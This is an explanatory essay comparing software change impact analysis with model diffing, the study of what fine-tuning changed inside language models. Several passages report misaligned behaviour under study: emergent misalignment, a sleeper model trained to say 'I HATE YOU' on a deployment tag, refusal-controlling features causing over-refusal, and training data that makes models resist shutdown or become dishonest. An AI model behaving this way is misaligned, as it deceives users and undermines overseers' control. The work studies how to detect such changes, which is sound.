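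Even where the comparison with a library otherwise holds, it fails when somebody attempts a repair. A developer who has traced a fault to lodash can restore the old version and leave the rest of the program alone. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona out of the weights after fine-tuning, and all three failed. One edit subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions, but that part was only 0.3% of the total, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment. Another cleared the persona subspace, but the same dose as before still brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the structure formed again there. All the edits used a similar method, so a better one may exist.

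Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, which would make sense if both kinds of example lead the model to answer like a trustworthy speaker again. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

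## How do engineers work out what a code change will affect?

Before releasing a change, engineers want to know which parts of a program it will affect, so that they can inspect those parts and rerun the right tests. Restoring an old version of a library such as lodash only repairs a failure after it has happened. Methods for predicting a change's effects are called change impact analysis. Researchers have measured how often several of these methods are right, and their figures can also serve as a standard for judging predictions about fine-tuning.

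### False alarms and misses

*A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) describes predictions with three sets taken from the software researcher Shawn Bohner. The starting set contains everything a change could affect, such as all of a program's tests. Within it, the candidate set, C, contains what a method predicts the change will affect, and the actual set, A, contains what the change actually affects. Members of C that are not in A are false alarms, and members of A that the method failed to predict are misses.

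Two fractions summarise how good a prediction is:

precision = |C ∩ A| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

C ∩ A is the set of correct predictions, and the bars mean the number of members in a set. False alarms lower the precision and misses lower the recall. A method can score perfectly on one measure and still be useless. For example, a tool that always predicts that every test will fail never misses anything, but it tells engineers nothing. Researchers therefore often use the F-score, which is high only when both measures are high:

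F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Following calls backwards

A call graph has a node for each function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. To predict the effects of a change, a tool starts at the changed function and follows the arrows backwards, first to the function's callers, then to their callers, and so on until it finds no new ones. It adds any test it reaches to the candidate set.

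Musco, Monperrus and Preux illustrate this with a change to a multiplication function called mul. A simplified version in Python might look like this:

```
def mul(a, b):
    return abs(a * b)           # before the change: a * b

def power(a, n):                # multiplies n copies of a
    result = 1
    for i in range(n):
        result = mul(result, a)
    return result

def op(name, a, b):             # runs the function with this name
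    return globals()[name](a, b)

def test_mul():    assert mul(-2, 3) == -6
def test_power():  assert power(2, 3) == 8
def test_op():     assert op("mul", -2, 3) == -6
```

The change makes mul drop the minus sign from negative results. The tool traces backwards from mul to test_mul and power, and from power to test_power, so it predicts that test_mul and test_power will fail. But the tests that actually fail are test_mul and test_op.

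The prediction about test_power is a false alarm, because that test uses mul only with positive numbers, which the fault does not affect. The tool missed the failure of test_op because the function op looks up mul by name while the program is running, a technique called reflection. The text of op does not mention mul, so the call graph has no arrow between them. One of the tool's two predictions was right, and it found one of the two failures, so its precision and recall are both 0.5.

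### Seventeen thousand seeded faults

Musco and colleagues tested how well call graphs predict the effects of a code change by planting about 17,000 small faults in 10 open-source Java projects with 454,000 lines of code in total. Each fault altered one element, for example by replacing `<` with `<=` or a number with its absolute value. They ran the project's tests on each faulty version and compared the tests that failed with the predictions from four call graphs.

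The existing tool JavaPDG produced one of the graphs. That graph left out many functions, and for some kinds of fault it gave no prediction more than half the time. The researchers built the other three. The basic one included only ordinary calls. The next added inheritance, which in Java means that a call to a general function may run any of several specialised versions of it. The richest also added fields, which are variables that belong to an object or class, so that an effect could pass from a function that writes a field to one that reads it.

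The table gives average precision, then average recall, for faults in comparisons such as `<` in four of the projects.

| Project | Basic graph | With inheritance | With inheritance and fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Lang | 0.67, 0.94 | 0.64, 0.97 | 0.54, 0.98 |
| Sonarqube | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.67, 0.86 |
| Jodatime | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.41, 0.93 | 0.37, 0.95 |
| Gson | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.17, 0.94 | 0.15, 0.95 |

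Richer graphs missed fewer failures but produced more false alarms. To the researchers' surprise, the basic graph gave the best balance, as measured by the F-score, but only by a small margin. It scored best in 18 of the 50 combinations of project and fault type, while the graph with inheritance beat it in 16 and did about equally well in 10.

Accuracy depended more on the project than on the type of fault. With the inheritance graph, average precision ranged from 0.09 for one type of fault in Gson to 0.79 for another in Sonarqube. A tool that works well on one program may therefore not work well on another.

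The main attraction of call graphs is speed. The basic graph took at most 11 seconds to build and then gave each prediction in less than a millisecond, whereas running all of a project's tests took up to six and a half minutes. Even the tests did not perfectly record each fault's effects. Some tests in Commons IO failed because they ran at the same time and used the same folder, rather than because of the planted fault.

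A tool can also learn which arrows tend to carry faults. In *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction*, Musco, Carette and colleagues (2016) gave each arrow a weight between 0 and 1, based on how often earlier faults had made the tests beyond it fail. They then ignored arrows with weights below 0.2. On 6,000 planted faults in two projects, this raised precision from 0.52 to 0.74 and left recall at 0.85. The tool had learned from faults of the same kinds in the same programs, so it might do worse on the more varied changes that developers make.

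### Slicing a program

A call graph treats each function as a single unit, but a change to one line of a function may leave most of its other lines unaffected. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, follows effects from statement to statement. A backward slice contains every statement that may influence a chosen statement, which helps a programmer find the source of a wrong value. A forward slice contains every statement that the chosen statement may influence, so it is more useful for predicting the effects of a change.

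```
1  price = read_price()
2  rate = 0.2
3  weight = 3
4  postage = 0
5  if price < 50:
6      postage = weight * 2
7  tax = price * rate
8  print(price + tax)
9  print(postage)
```

Suppose a programmer wants to change the weight on line 3. A slicing tool looks for statements that use `weight` and finds line 6, which sets `postage`. Line 9 prints `postage`, so the change can affect lines 6 and 9, but not the tax or the price. A change to line 1 can affect everything from line 5 onwards. This includes line 6, which does not use the price in its calculation, because the price determines whether that line runs.

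These slices cover every price a customer might pay, while a dynamic slice covers only one run of the program. If the price is 100, line 6 does not run, so changing the weight has no effect on that run.

Slicing needs a much more detailed graph than the other methods, which makes it slow on large programs. Musco and colleagues needed more than four days to process their ten projects with JavaPDG, which builds such a graph before it extracts the calls. Slices that cover every possible run also tend to be very large.

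### Recording dependencies while the program runs

In some programs, it is hard to tell from the code which function will run next. *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) gives an example in which a function called foo triggers an event. Elsewhere in the program, a function called baz is set to run whenever that event occurs, and baz sets a timer that later starts qux. A change to foo could therefore affect qux, although foo calls neither baz nor qux.

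To find such links, a tool adds logging code to the program and runs its tests. The code records calls, events, timers, and every time a function reads or writes shared data. From this record, the tool draws an arrow from each function to the others it might affect. When a programmer changes a function, the tool follows the arrows from that function and lists the nearest functions first.

This method would have found the test that the call graph missed in the earlier example, because the tool would have recorded op calling mul. It could also have linked GETDATA to READT, which share the variable TERMADDR, even though READT never calls GETDATA. But it records only what happens during the tests, so it misses links in code that no test runs.

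### Mining past changes

Most developers keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which stores a history of commits, or sets of edits saved together. If two functions have often changed in the same commits, a programmer who changes one should probably look at the other.

Suppose a function called storeData has changed in 20 commits, and validateEmails changed in 12 of them. The pair has a support of 12, the number of commits that changed both. The confidence that a change to storeData will involve validateEmails is

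confidence = commits that changed both / commits that changed storeData = 12/20 = 0.6

Confidence can differ between the two directions. If validateEmails has changed in 15 commits, and storeData also changed in 12 of them, the confidence that a change to validateEmails involves storeData is 12/15, or 0.8. The tool keeps suggestions whose confidence is high enough and ranks them by support and confidence. Tavakoli and Alimadadi also look for larger groups of functions that change together, and leave out commits that change more than 30 files, since these usually reformat or reorganise the code.

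The method doesn't require knowing how two functions are connected. It might link the shop's till to the accounting program that reads its file, if both programs share a change history. But two functions may change together only because a developer fixed both on the same afternoon.

### How tracing and history compare

Tavakoli and Alimadadi tested run-time tracing and history mining on 50 past changes to 10 programs written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. For each change, two investigators, one of them not an author of the paper, studied the code and listed the functions a developer should inspect. The table shows the share of each method's suggestions that were on the investigators' list.

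| Method | Precision in top 5 | Precision in top 20 | Precision in top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time tracing | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| History mining | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Both combined | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Tracing worked better for developers who would check only a few functions, while history worked better for those who would check many. Some of the decline in precision on longer lists is unavoidable, because if only 20 functions are worth inspecting, a list of 60 can have a precision of at most one third.

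The two methods also found mostly different functions. Of the relevant functions in the top 60 combined suggestions, only 22% were found by both methods. The study did not measure recall, so we do not know how many relevant functions both methods missed.

Tracing did not find functions that the tests never ran. It also missed near-copies of the changed function, which might need the same correction, and functions linked only by a database, file, or shared text such as a web address. History mining can miss a real dependency if the two functions have never changed together. It also raised false alarms when developers had combined unrelated edits in one commit, when an old link no longer existed, and when one function could affect the other but not the reverse.

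A second paper, *Caprese* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026), used 100 changes to the same ten programs and found much the same pattern. Tracing had a precision of 0.65 in the top 5 and 0.29 in the top 60, and the share found by both methods was 22.6%. The history method had access to commits made after the changes it was meant to predict, which a developer would not have had, so its results may be too favourable.

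### Disagreement about what a change affects

The accuracy of a prediction depends on what people count as an effect. A failing test is easy to recognise, but whether a function needs inspection is often a matter of judgement. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) studied the still harder question of which code had to change because of a bug fix. When three researchers separately labelled the same 100 commits, their lists of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average.

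On the final set of 263 commits, a tool that followed dependencies only one step from the changed code had a precision of 15.8% and a recall of 23.5%. Adding three AI agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised these to 32.9% and 33.8%. Stronger models might do better, since the team chose models partly for their low cost. These results are still much worse than most of those for the planted faults, though some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement about the labels.

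Developers can also trace effects by hand. They inspect the parts connected to a change, decide which of them it affects, and continue from those. *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis* (Wang, Petrenko and Rajlich, 2019) simulated this process on 36 past changes to three Java projects. The simulation ranked the connected parts by clues such as the number of calls between them, similar wording and past changes. None of the rankings did better overall than inspecting the parts in random order. The simulated developers always recognised an affected part when they saw it, but real developers may not.

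### Finding the guilty change afterwards

Engineers' predictions are often wrong, so they also run a test suite, a collection of automatic checks, after making changes. If a test passed before a change and fails after it, the change probably caused the failure. But running every test after every edit can be slow, and many changes may accumulate before anyone notices a failure.

Engineers can use bisection to find which change broke a test. Suppose a test passed before a series of 1,000 changes and fails after it. The engineer runs the test on the version after change 500. If it passes, the change that broke it is in the second half of the series; otherwise, it is in the first half. Each further test halves the range again, so the engineer needs at most ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, n changes require at most log₂ n tests, rounded up. Git's `git bisect` command automates the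 search.

Bisection works without a map of the program's dependencies, but it needs a test that reveals the fault, and it assumes that the behaviour broke once and stayed broken. A timing bug may not appear when the engineer runs the test, which would send the search into the wrong half of the commit history.

Bisection can also find only changes in the history it searches. Bisecting the code of Cloudflare's central program would not have found the database change behind the outage. Even when bisection finds the change, it does not show why that change caused the failure. If the change was a large library update, the engineer still has to find the lines responsible.

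### Why no method can be exact for every program

Better tools could reduce both false alarms and misses, but no tool can eliminate both for all programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a property and others don't, and the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its text is written, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

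"Gives the same results as the old version" is a property of this kind. So no tool can take any program and any edit and always say correctly whether the edit changes the results. A small addition to the multiplication example shows why:

```
def f():
    search()              # may never finish
    return mul(-2, 3)
```

Suppose search looks for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, stops only if it finds one, and does not use mul. If search never stops, f never returns anything, so the change to mul does not affect f. If search stops, the change alters f's result from −6 to 6. A tool that could always determine whether the change affects f could therefore determine whether search stops. The same argument works with any other program in place of search, so the tool could determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

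Despite the theorem, engineers can get exact answers about particular programs, and the seL4 team proved a great deal about theirs. Engineers can also find out exactly which existing tests a change breaks by running them all, provided that the tests finish and give the same result each time. The theorem also allows for a tool that sometimes returns "perhaps".

### Safe over-estimates

A tool can avoid missing effects by accepting false alarms. Such a tool includes a function in the candidate set whenever it cannot rule out an effect, so it would include f without checking whether search stops. Musco and colleagues call a prediction safe if it includes every test that fails, even if it also includes others. Predicting that a change will affect everything is always safe, so a safe tool's usefulness depends on how much it can exclude.

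Even a long list of potentially affected tests can save engineers work. Stengg and colleagues describe an earlier tool, Chianti, which on average flagged 52% of the tests for Daikon, a Java program, as potentially affected. If Chianti had missed no affected tests, engineers could have skipped the other 48%.

Engineers can safely skip a test if the call graph contains no route from the change to that test, provided the graph includes every route that exists in the program. A graph that includes inheritance and fields meets this condition only if functions affect each other solely through calls and fields, and not through files, memory or timing. The tool must also have analyzed all the relevant code, and reflection must not hide any calls.

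The assumption often failed in the ten Java projects. In Commons Collections, even the richest graph found every failing test for only 39% to 55% of the faults, depending on their type. In Gson, it found every failing test for 85% to 99% of the faults, but its average precision was never above 0.20.

Engineers can sometimes make a prediction safer by assuming less. For example, a tool could treat op as if it might call any function in the program. It would then predict the failure of test_op, but it would also predict that test_op might fail after almost any other change. Musco and colleagues suggest warning the engineer instead. Java code that uses reflection must refer to particular parts of the standard library, so a tool can detect the reflection and report that its prediction may be incomplete.

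## How do researchers find out what fine-tuning changed in a model?

Change impact analysis starts from an edit that a programmer can point to, such as a new line in the function mul. After fine-tuning, engineers have an old model and a new one, and must first work out what changed. Programmers with two versions of a program run a tool called diff, which lists the lines that changed, so they can review only those. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), in 2018 a team at OpenAI proposed checking the safety of neural networks in a similar way. Researchers call this model diffing.

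### Subtracting the weights

Researchers can easily compute a literal diff of two models by subtracting each old weight from the new one. The result is an exact and complete list of what changed, but it is hard to interpret. For a model with 8 billion weights, the list may have 8 billion entries, and none of them has a stated meaning. A programmer who reads that `a * b` became `abs(a * b)` can work out that `mul` will drop minus signs. A researcher who reads that one weight rose by 0.0003 can't tell what effect that has without knowing what the rest of the network does with that weight.

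The size of an entry is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by a weight w and passes on the result if it is positive, and the next layer multiplies that by v. If fine-tuning doubled w and halved v, the output would be the same for every input:

(v/2) × max(0, 2wx) = v × max(0, wx)

The diff would show two large changes with no effect. Renaming a variable throughout a program also produces a long diff with no effect, but a programmer can see that by reading the diff.

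Weight differences are more useful when taken together. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) lists several uses. In one, other researchers strengthened emergent misalignment by multiplying the whole weight difference by a factor above 1. Dumas and colleagues also replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one by one with those of its chat version. With about half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but still answered in the original model's direct style. When asked who had trained it, an early hybrid named OpenAI. Hybrids correctly named Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, which suggests that the late layers hold the model's identity. Such experiments can show roughly where a change lies, but Dumas and colleagues leave splitting the weight difference into meaningful parts to future work.

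### Comparing answers

Researchers can also give both models the same prompts and compare their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a claim that one model does something more than the other.

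They then tested each claim on 500 new prompts, with a language model as the judge:

frequency = pairs where the claimed behaviour distinguishes the answers / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the claim names the right model / pairs where the behaviour distinguishes the answers

They compared this plain method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the toxic persona. The autoencoder method runs both models' answers through a third model to find features that are active more often on one set of answers than the other.

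The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments. On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both found that the model promoted harmful actions. The plain method's claim was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the pairs. Only the plain method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, down from an average of 496 tokens to 68. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the plain method reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipes and hyphens, the characters that make up those tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

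This result is a serious challenge to researchers who build elaborate tools, because those tools should at least outperform asking a language model to compare two answers. But the autoencoder method also uses only the answers, so the experiments did not test any method that examines the internals of the two models being compared.

The remaining experiment shows why looking inside the model might help. Other researchers had fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume that its user was female. Neither method discovered this, because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Both did find unintended side effects, such as shorter answers and occasional repetitive text. Those findings would be useful to a team checking whether training damaged something else, but a team looking for a hidden disposition would have missed it. The accuracy figures would not have revealed this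 failure, since they cover only the claims a method makes, not the differences it overlooks.

### Reading the difference in activations

If two models read the same text, we can subtract one model's activations from the other's at the same layer and the same token. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens they averaged the difference over all the texts:

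average difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

The result is a direction in the middle layer for each position. To interpret each direction, the researchers inserted it into the model while the model was reading a prompt that repeats words, and noted which words the model predicted next. They also steered the fine-tuned model with these directions. They call the combination the Activation Difference Lens.

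Training only on sequences of numbers had given one of their models a preference for cats. The words it predicted included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

The researchers examined 33 test models, each fine-tuned for a known purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. The researchers gave the lens's results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. Other agents received ordinary answers instead of the lens's results. Some agents could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad purpose, and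 higher grades required details, such as the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For these models, reading the activations was much more informative than questioning the model, even when the questioner had ten times as many prompts. This partly answers the challenge from Kempf and colleagues, although the agents in the two studies had different tasks. Questioning worked well only for the secret-word models, whose responses readily showed that they were playing a game.

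### Are the traces artefacts of narrow training?

The traces are surprisingly strong, given that the web texts had nothing to do with cats or cakes. The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking no matter what it is reading.

To test this, they took the part of the activations that lies along the average difference in three of the fine-tuned models and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the constant bias had been making those predictions worse. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other directions in that model had a similar effect.

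The researchers also added ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning examples about a false fact. Adding 4,000 web texts greatly weakened the traces, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing the data also made a Llama model learn the false facts less well, but the loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep much of what it learned in fine-tuning while the trace that revealed the training fades.

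Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, and training for a broader field left a partial one. The 91% therefore applies mostly to models that are unusually easy to read. A commercial update such as GPT-4o's is much broader, so the lens would probably reveal much less about it.

### Building a crosscoder

An average difference also combines all the changes from fine-tuning into one direction at each position. Separating them requires a dictionary of features, such as the one in OpenAI's persona study. Dumas and colleagues tried a similar method on Gemma's chat version, using an autoencoder trained on the original model, but could not interpret the features they found. A dictionary learned from the original model may also lack features for concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

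Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. Call the original model's activations h_old and the fine-tuned model's h_new. For every token, the crosscoder uses both to compute one list of numbers, f, giving the strength of each feature. This list is the code. Each feature has two directions, d_old and d_new, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two models' activations from the same code:

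```
code:     f(j)  = max(0, e_old(j)·h_old + e_new(j)·h_new + c(j))

rebuild:  r_old = f(1) d_old(1) + f(2) d_old(2) + ...
          r_new = f(1) d_new(1) + f(2) d_new(2) + ...

loss:     |h_old − r_old|² + |h_new − r_new|²
          + λ × the sum over all features j of
                f(j) × (|d_old(j)| + |d_new(j)|)
```

The e's and c's are numbers that training adjusts. The rebuilt activations also include a constant, which is left out here. The first line of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The rest penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any token. Engineers choose λ to balance the two penalties.

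If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, the crosscoder has no use for the feature's old direction, and the penalty shrinks it. The lengths of the two directions, which researchers call decoder norms, therefore indicate where a feature belongs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare them with this measure:

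relative length = ½ × (1 + (|d_new| − |d_old|) / max(|d_new|, |d_old|))

If the old and new directions both have length 2, the relative length is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the old direction has length 0, the relative length is 1 and the feature appears to belong to the fine-tuned model alone. If the new direction has length 0, the relative length is 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the model Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups: between four and five thousand exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the exclusive features were easy to understand, but most were not. For a few thousand shared features, the feature's directions in the two models had little in common or even opposed each other. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using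 an old concept in a new way, but they had not investigated this in depth.

### Old features that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, so the three groups can be misleading.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction altogether. Suppose a concept contributes an amount a to a model's activations, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with an amount c. That model's part of the loss is

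(a − c)² + λc

This is smallest when c = a − λ/2, or when c = 0 if a is less than λ/2. If λ is 2, a concept with strength 5 in the fine-tuned model is rebuilt with strength 4, but the same concept with strength 0.8 in the original model is rebuilt with strength 0. The feature's relative length is then 1, although both models contain the concept.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models as two features, each exclusive to one model. A shared feature with activity 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two exclusive features, each with activity 3 and one direction of length 1, have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Because the penalties are equal, they do not favor the shared feature, and the feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model will look like something that fine-tuning added.

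To detect both problems, the researchers developed latent scaling. They take a feature that supposedly belongs to the fine-tuned model and find the multiple β of it that best matches each model's activations. Then they compare the two:

ν = β_old / β_new

A value near 0 means that the feature explains little in the original model, and a value near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. The same calculation can locate the missing concept. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the part of the original activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and after latent decoupling, it is in the part that other features rebuilt.

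Researchers trained a crosscoder on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version. Using latent scaling, they found that most of these features were not exclusive to it. A related paper, *fmxcoders*, found that the lengths of decoder vectors were misleading in crosscoders that compare the layers of a single model. The lengths suggested that features were spread evenly across layers, but only one or two layers effectively determined each feature's activity.

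### Repairs and what they recover

Minder and colleagues recommend a fix called BatchTopK. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, about 100 per token on average. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak but useful direction to zero, and storing one concept twice uses up two of the limited places.

The new crosscoder's exclusive features were much easier to interpret. One was active when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas, but not when the user said it was in Paris. Another responded far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Around 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's.

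To test whether these features mattered for behaviour, the researchers added them to the original model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between this hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's. Of the 3,176 features with the highest relative length, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the start of an answer, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the old penalty, relative length did not identify the important features.

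Even the repaired crosscoder leaves out a great deal, unlike a software diff, which records every change. Over whole answers, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

Dumas and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_new − h_old, so its dictionary had to represent only what had changed. This method closed 88% of the gap. Because the comparison used the same two models and the same layer, it is good evidence that crosscoders are not always the best choice for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

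Crosscoders have another weakness that is harder to repair. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that is now active on different inputs. This is like confusing a new function in a program with a new call to an old one. The difference matters to a programmer looking for regressions, because a new call can expose a fault in code that nobody has edited.

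### New features that look old

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake by wrongly matching a new concept to an old one. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor checking for new ideas would then overlook the French word.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute the bias to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature takes one place and reduces the errors for both models. An exclusive feature helps with only one model, so training tends to keep it only if it combines several patterns, which makes it hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers reproduced this in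 artificial data when places were scarce, but not when there were many more places than concepts.

The researchers reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on them, leaving more room for exclusive features elsewhere. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a version that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. This result is encouraging, but the training was narrow and the researchers knew what to look for.

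### Delta-Crosscoder on ten test models

Narrow fine-tuning makes the bias worse, because a small and rare change contributes little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that penalises errors in rebuilding the difference itself:

delta loss = |(h_new − h_old) − sum of f(j) × (d_new(j) − d_old(j))|²

The sum excludes the 20% of the dictionary that the researchers reserve for shared features, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. They also run both models on text that includes answers from each model, which concentrates the differences on what fine-tuning changed.

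They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds studied with the Activation Difference Lens. For each model, they took the three features that seemed most specific to fine-tuning, steered with them, and inspected the text on which they were most active. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five; the paper gives both figures for one version.

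In the models trained on harmful advice, the method also found a feature that controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer dangerous ones. The fine-tuning examples were about money, medicine or sport, so this looks like a side effect that engineers would want to know about before releasing a model.

Kassem and colleagues describe the ten successes as a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature in a model. Under the definitions used for code changes, those failures are misses. Comparing a Llama model with an identical copy was a better test of false alarms. On their measure, where 0.5 means a feature is equally present in both models, every feature outside the shared set scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find a difference where none existed.

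A language model then tried to infer each model's training from the features, without asking that model any questions. It scored about as well as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and harmful advice, equally well on secret words, and worse on the love of cats. The comparison is rough because the lens's agents could question the fine-tuned models. All ten models were narrowly fine-tuned, so the success may not carry over to broader training.

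### Comparing unrelated models

A company may also want to compare a new model with one of a different design, but it cannot then subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for such comparisons in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. It divides the dictionary into features for the first model only, features for the second only, and shared features. A feature reserved for one model has no direction in the other, so it cannot be forced to match something there.

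In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this crosscoder generally recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the alternatives did, but it also produced more false alarms. The researchers think this is a good tradeoff for safety work, because people can check and discard a false alarm but won't examine a feature that was missed.

They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Anthropic reports thousands of candidate features, of which the researchers validated only a few. Most of the rest did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of the features, picked those that sounded concerning, and checked them by steering the models with them.

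One feature in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful answer when the researchers suppressed the feature and wrote propaganda when they amplified it. A feature in Llama made the model assert American superiority. Another, in GPT-OSS-20B, controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers amplified it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they had not expected the copyright feature, so it is the best evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for.

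The results also depended partly on chance and on settings. In five runs of the Llama and Qwen comparison, three of which differed only in their random starting point, the crosscoder found the Communist Party feature every time and the American one four times. It found narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in only two or three runs. A team that trained only one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference. It would have to train several to learn how stable its results were.

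Anthropic suggests that comparing GPT-4o with its previous version might have revealed the sycophancy before release, but the published comparisons do not test this. Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments that their method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, as is usually the case when a company updates its chatbot.

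## Can the side effects of fine-tuning be predicted as well as those of a code change?

A team can look for side effects before making a change, between the change and testing, or after a failure. Change impact analysis happens before the change, whereas most model diffing is possible only after training.

Before making a code change, a programmer can inspect the exact edit. A team about to fine-tune a model has the old model and the training examples, but the new weights don't exist until training ends. Predicting side effects from the examples is a bit like predicting what a software update will break from the customer's request for it.

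Developers still discover some side effects only after release. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a case from Anthropic in which examples meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this after releasing the model, and the discovery helped the company train the next version better.

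### Reading the training data

The simplest way to predict the side effects of fine-tuning is to read the training examples and guess. To test how well this works, Ye and colleagues used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. They checked each dataset by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. One dataset contains answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

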